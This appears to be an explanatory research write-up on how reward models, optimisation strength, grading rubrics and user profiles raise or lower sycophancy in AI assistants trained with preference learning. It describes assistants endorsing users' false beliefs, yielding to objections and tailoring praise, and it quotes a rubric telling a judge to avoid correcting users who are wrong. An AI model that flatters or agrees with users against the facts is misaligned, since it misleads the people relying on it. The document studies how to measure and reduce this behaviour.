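Existing tests don't always cover all three rates. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a set of 3,298 prompts in which each claim is invalid, contested or impossible to verify, so an assistant that strongly challenged every user would show no inappropriate agreement. A researcher who uses these prompts needs to add some in which the user is right.

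### How optimisation changes the rate of agreement

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting has an ideal solution, which training tries to approximate. It gives each answer a new probability:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here π<sub>0</sub> is the starting policy, r is the reward and β is the strength of optimisation. This β is the inverse of the one in the DPO formula. Z(x) is the average of e<sup>βr</sup> over the starting policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

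Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues gives the resulting change in behaviour. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects the user. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z(x)}$$

The left side is the change in how often the assistant agrees. The covariance is positive if the starting policy's agreeing answers have a higher average e<sup>βr</sup> than its correcting answers, so optimisation increases agreement in exactly that case. Because A is either 0 or 1, the right side simplifies to

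$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

where p is how often the starting policy agrees, m<sub>1</sub> is the average of e<sup>βr</sup> among its agreeing answers, and m<sub>0</sub> is the average among its correcting ones.

Suppose the starting policy endorses the 24-hour rule in 10% of its answers, every endorsing answer scores 1, every correcting answer scores 0, and β is 1. Then m<sub>1</sub> is 2.72, m<sub>0</sub> is 1 and Z is 0.1 × 2.72 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.17. The endorsement rate rises by 0.09 × 1.72 / 1.17, or about 0.13, so the trained assistant endorses the rule in 23% of its answers.

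The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting policy agrees half the time and close to zero when it almost never agrees. The next table compares an old protocol with a new one. The old protocol's reward model scores endorsing answers 1 point higher than correcting ones, while the new protocol's reward model scores endorsing answers 1 point lower.

| Starting policy endorses the rule | After training, old protocol | After training, new protocol | Difference (points) |
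|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.04% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 23.2% | 3.9% | 19.3 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.2 |

The reward model improves by the same amount in every row. Detecting that improvement by the usual standard would take about 46 answers from each assistant if the policy starts at 10%, but roughly 4,400 if it starts at 0.1%. A researcher who tests a well-informed assistant on easy misconceptions could therefore wrongly conclude that the labels made no difference, because the assistant had almost no endorsements to increase or reduce.

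Strong optimisation can make the assistant endorse the false belief much more often, even if it rarely did so at the start. With β = 5, each endorsing answer becomes about 148 times as likely relative to a correcting one, and under the old protocol the endorsement rate would rise from 0.1% to 13%. It makes sense to include prompts on which the starting policy already endorses the false belief fairly often, and to report results for ordinary prompts separately.

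### When strong optimisation reverses the result

The reward gap determines whether agreement rises or falls when optimisation is weak, but a few answers with very high scores can matter more than the average when it is strong.

Suppose half of a policy's answers agree with a user who is wrong, and all of them score 1. The other half correct the user. Of these, 99% score 0, and the remaining 1%, which explain the mistake unusually well, score 4. The correcting answers average only 0.04, so the reward gap is +0.96. With β = 1, agreement rises from 50% to 64%, as the gap suggests. But it falls to 19% with β = 2 and to 1% with β = 3, because e<sup>βr</sup> grows much faster with β for answers that score 4 than for answers that score 1.

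Best-of-N gives the same reversal. The policy agrees 92% of the time with N = 16, when it probably hasn't drawn an excellent correction. With N = 64 the figure is 73%, and with N = 1,000 it is under 1%. In Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 3, the change under best-of-N is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\left(A,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

where U is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than the one in question. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so doubling every score changes nothing. This makes best-of-N a convenient way to compare reward models whose scores have different scales.

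The reversal can also go the other way, which is more worrying. A new protocol might help raters reject most false endorsements but still let them be fooled by an occasional very persuasive one. Its reward model would have a negative gap and do well under weak optimisation, but strong optimisation would produce the very persuasive false endorsements. Tests should therefore use more than one optimisation strength, including the one the company uses.

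Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the gap predicts the assistant's behavior in practice. They divided prompts by whether a reward model's gap was positive or negative, measured on answers that another model had been instructed to write. They then used the same reward model for best-of-N selection on answers from a version of Llama 3 that had been trained to follow instructions but had not yet had preference training. As N increased, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap.

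This result is partly expected, because the reward model that produced the gaps also selected the answers. But the test does show that a gap measured on answers written to specific instructions can predict the direction of change in answers that a different policy writes without those instructions. In the same study, a version of the policy trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, was more sycophantic than the starting policy. Without a matching version trained on different labels, we can't tell how much the labels contributed.

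When comparing protocols, the most informative prompts are those where one reward model's gap is positive and the other's is negative. The two assistants should move in opposite directions on these prompts. If they do so with best-of-N but not with reinforcement learning, the researcher should check for a problem in the training before concluding that the labels are at fault.

### Claude 2's reward model and two alternatives

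In 2023 Sharma and colleagues compared answers selected by the reward model for Claude 2 with answers selected by a "non-sycophantic" version of it, made by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation. They drew 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. They tested three kinds of sycophancy: praising an argument more because the user liked it, changing a factual answer to match the user's guess, and analysing a poem without correcting the user's mistake about who wrote it.

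The ordinary reward model consistently selected more sycophantic answers than the prompted version did. Compared with no selection, though, the ordinary model made the assistant less likely to follow users' guesses or repeat their mistakes about poems.

During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the assistant became more likely to tailor its praise and to repeat users' mistakes about poems. Under best-of-N with the same reward model, it repeated those mistakes less often. The two methods started from different models and used different prompts, so the study can't show which difference was responsible. Still, the opposite results are a reason not to assume that a best-of-N result will hold after training.

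In a second experiment, the researchers told the helpful-only model to be sycophantic and drew 4,096 answers about each of the 266 misconceptions. They also added an oracle, a hypothetical reward model that always prefers a truthful answer. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the oracle. Across all the misconceptions, selecting with the ordinary reward model reduced sycophancy somewhat less than selecting with the prompted version, and much less than selecting with the oracle.

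The oracle would have chosen any answer that corrected the user, so its 25% means that for about a quarter of the hardest misconceptions, none of the policy's 4,096 answers was a correction. Better labels could therefore have removed at most 50 of the 75 points in this test. An oracle would be just as useful in a comparison of protocols, because it shows how much improvement the policy allows. If unwarranted agreement is 30% with the old protocol, 26% with the new one and 24% with the oracle, the new protocol has achieved two-thirds of the possible reduction.

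The prompted reward model learned from the same labels as the ordinary version, so it is only a stand-in for one trained on better labels. The experiment shows that a less sycophantic reward model leads to less sycophantic answers, but not that any group of raters would produce labels that yield such a model. Real labels could work better than the prompt, for instance by teaching the reward model facts that a request for honesty can't supply. They could also work worse, because raters may ignore an instruction that a model follows.

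Another alternative leaves the labels alone and subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest penalty that stops optimisation from increasing agreement on a prompt is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example where endorsements of the 24-hour rule rose from 10% to 23%, the penalty is 1, and the rate stays at 10%. They didn't train an assistant this way, but they cite earlier work in which penalising agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement and to identify which users are wrong. If it can't identify which users are wrong, it would discourage the assistant from agreeing with users who are right. A company deciding whether to pay for a new protocol could still include a penalty as an extra comparison, because it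 may be much cheaper.

### Why a more accurate reward model may not train a better assistant

The driving-game experiments of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed that better-looking choices don't always lead to better driving. With language models, it is also possible for a reward model to rank answers perfectly and still train a policy slowly.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this to reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores are for answers the policy is likely to write. If those answers all get nearly the same score, the policy receives little guidance about which to write more often. The researchers prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer,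 other things being equal.

When all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers get another, the reward variance is p(1 − p) times the square of the gap between the two scores. The factor p(1 − p) also appears in the formula for the change in agreement. It explains why a reward model that quickly improves one policy may barely affect another that rarely writes the answers the reward model would penalise.

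To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each of six reward models and used a stronger reward model as the measure of true quality. Five correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. The sixth ranked every pair correctly, but the researchers had deliberately set its scores close together. Training with it improved the policy much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models.

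After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. These figures are rough because they come from six reward models, one of them artificial, and they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. A measure that combined variance with accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because a policy trained for long enough with an inaccurate reward model can start to get worse.

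A labelling protocol can affect the variance of a reward model's scores as well as its accuracy. Suppose raters choose the correction 55% of the time under one protocol and 90% under another. Reward models that fit these labels exactly both rank every correction first, so they are equally accurate. But if the policy initially endorses the 24-hour rule 10% of the time, ideal training with β = 1 reduces that to 8.3% under the first protocol and 1.2% under the second.

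For best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, since only the ranking matters. Malik and colleagues found a similar contrast in practice. They used each of 113 reward models to select from 16 answers to questions on mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. A reward model's score on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it selected. Scores on the factual questions correlated most closely with the results.

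The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, an early version of Tülu 3, with 17 reward models. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse assistants, but suitable reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Performance fell sharply when the reward model was trained from a different starting model than the policy or on different kinds of prompts.

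None of these experiments measured sycophancy, but they suggest that a protocol could improve a reward model by several points on a general test without visibly affecting the trained assistant. They also suggest that the reward models should start from the same model family as the policy, and that raters should label answers the policy wrote to prompts like those used in the later training. A mismatch wouldn't necessarily favour either protocol, but it could make both assistants perform so poorly that the difference between the protocols' labels no longer shows.

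### Sycophancy that other stages of training add

A policy that is already very sycophantic before preference training, like those Yang and colleagues tested, may have little room to become more so. SmolLM3 scored 91.8% both before and after preference training on a test of whether the assistant takes the user's side on matters of opinion.

Later training can also hide the effect of better labels. On the same test, OLMo 3 went from 79.6% to 81.8% during preference training, then to 93.5% after a stage that rewarded answers a computer could check. Testing only the finished model would mix any benefit from better labels with the large increase from the last stage. Testing the assistant immediately after preference training is safer, and testing it again after any later stages shows whether the benefit remains.

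Different tests can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Blank and colleagues found that preference training raised OLMo 3's sycophancy from 12% to 32% on their test of simple objections. Yang and colleagues used more elaborate rebuttals, some with supporting citations, and found a rise from 60.5% to 63.8%. The questions and scoring also differed, so the type of rebuttal may not fully explain the difference. But a test has less room to detect an increase if the assistant already gives in to most of its rebuttals.

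Two forms of sycophancy may also come from different stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 saved versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. In some tests, the prompt included a claim about the answer, such as "I think the answer is B". In others, the user objected after the model had answered.

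Models that had only learned to predict text shifted toward claims in the prompt and gave more weight to some sources than to others, but they usually kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every version with further training, including those trained only on example answers, gave in to such objections more often than the original did. Preference training then reduced this tendency in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2.

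A protocol comparison should therefore test both situations. Better preference labels might reduce one form of sycophancy and leave the other unchanged, and averaging the two results would understate the benefit.

Yao and colleagues also show how an assistant can seem less sycophantic without giving the user's opinion any less weight. They measured the lead of a model's own answer over the user's suggested answer, as the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, and how much the user's suggestion reduced that lead. For example, if the lead is 1 and the suggestion reduces it by 2, the model switches to the user's answer. If training increases the lead to 3 and the suggestion still reduces it by 2, the model keeps its own answer.

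In their models, training after the first stage made the lead two to twenty times larger but changed accuracy much less on most of the question sets. A firmer assistant resists bad suggestions, but it also resists users who correct its mistakes. A researcher with access to the assistant's probabilities should measure the lead and the effect of the suggestion separately. Without that access, the researcher can use prompts in which the user correctly challenges a wrong answer to test whether the assistant has merely become less likely to change any answer.

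### Rubrics, user profiles and competing rewards

Many companies use language models to grade answers during training, and the grading instructions can affect sycophancy too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with judges that followed different rubrics. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, one rubric emphasised it and another emphasised its opposite. The requests for rubrics didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric emphasising social harmony included the instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

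After 1,000 training steps, assistants trained with the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for those trained with the opposite rubrics. The rate was higher with the emphasising rubrics for all 20 values. An assistant trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time, so most of the 2.95-percentage-point difference came from the emphasising rubrics increasing inappropriate agreement.

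This is one of the few experiments to measure how changing the grading instructions affects an assistant's behaviour, though the graders were models and the instructions weren't designed to reduce agreement bias. The researchers also chose values that were likely to have an effect. When they picked 20 at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

An effect this small is easy to miss in a protocol experiment. Detecting a difference of 2.95 points between two assistants would take about 4,300 independent answers from each. A short trial could also have missed the difference, which was only 0.34 points after 10 training steps and 1.66 after 500. It was still growing when the experiment ended.

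Giving the assistant information about the user had a larger effect. In the same study, 14 models answered prompts with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. A matching profile placed directly before the prompt raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When a long conversation separated the matching profile from the prompt, inappropriate agreement was 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than with neither a profile nor a conversation.

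The users were synthetic and the prompts were written to tempt the assistant into agreeing, so these figures don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use. But if a company gives only one of the assistants access to user profiles during a trial, the profiles could easily affect the results more than the difference in labels does. Both assistants should answer the same prompts with the same profiles, and again without any, because the company needs to know before release whether a protocol's benefit disappears when profiles are present.

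A company may also combine several rewards, and the others can cancel out an improvement in one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it was sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals during training. They caution that such evidence is mostly observational and doesn't cleanly separate the possible causes.

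Suppose, with invented figures, that a new labelling protocol gives a reward model a gap of −0.85 on false-belief prompts, while a second reward based on users' immediate approval has a gap of +2. If the company weights them 70% and 30%, the combined gap is 0.7 × −0.85 + 0.3 × 2, or almost zero. The assistant then has no incentive on average to correct users, even though the reward model clearly favours correction. To find out what the labels contribute, the researcher should first train assistants with that reward model alone, then repeat the comparison with the combination the company plans to use.
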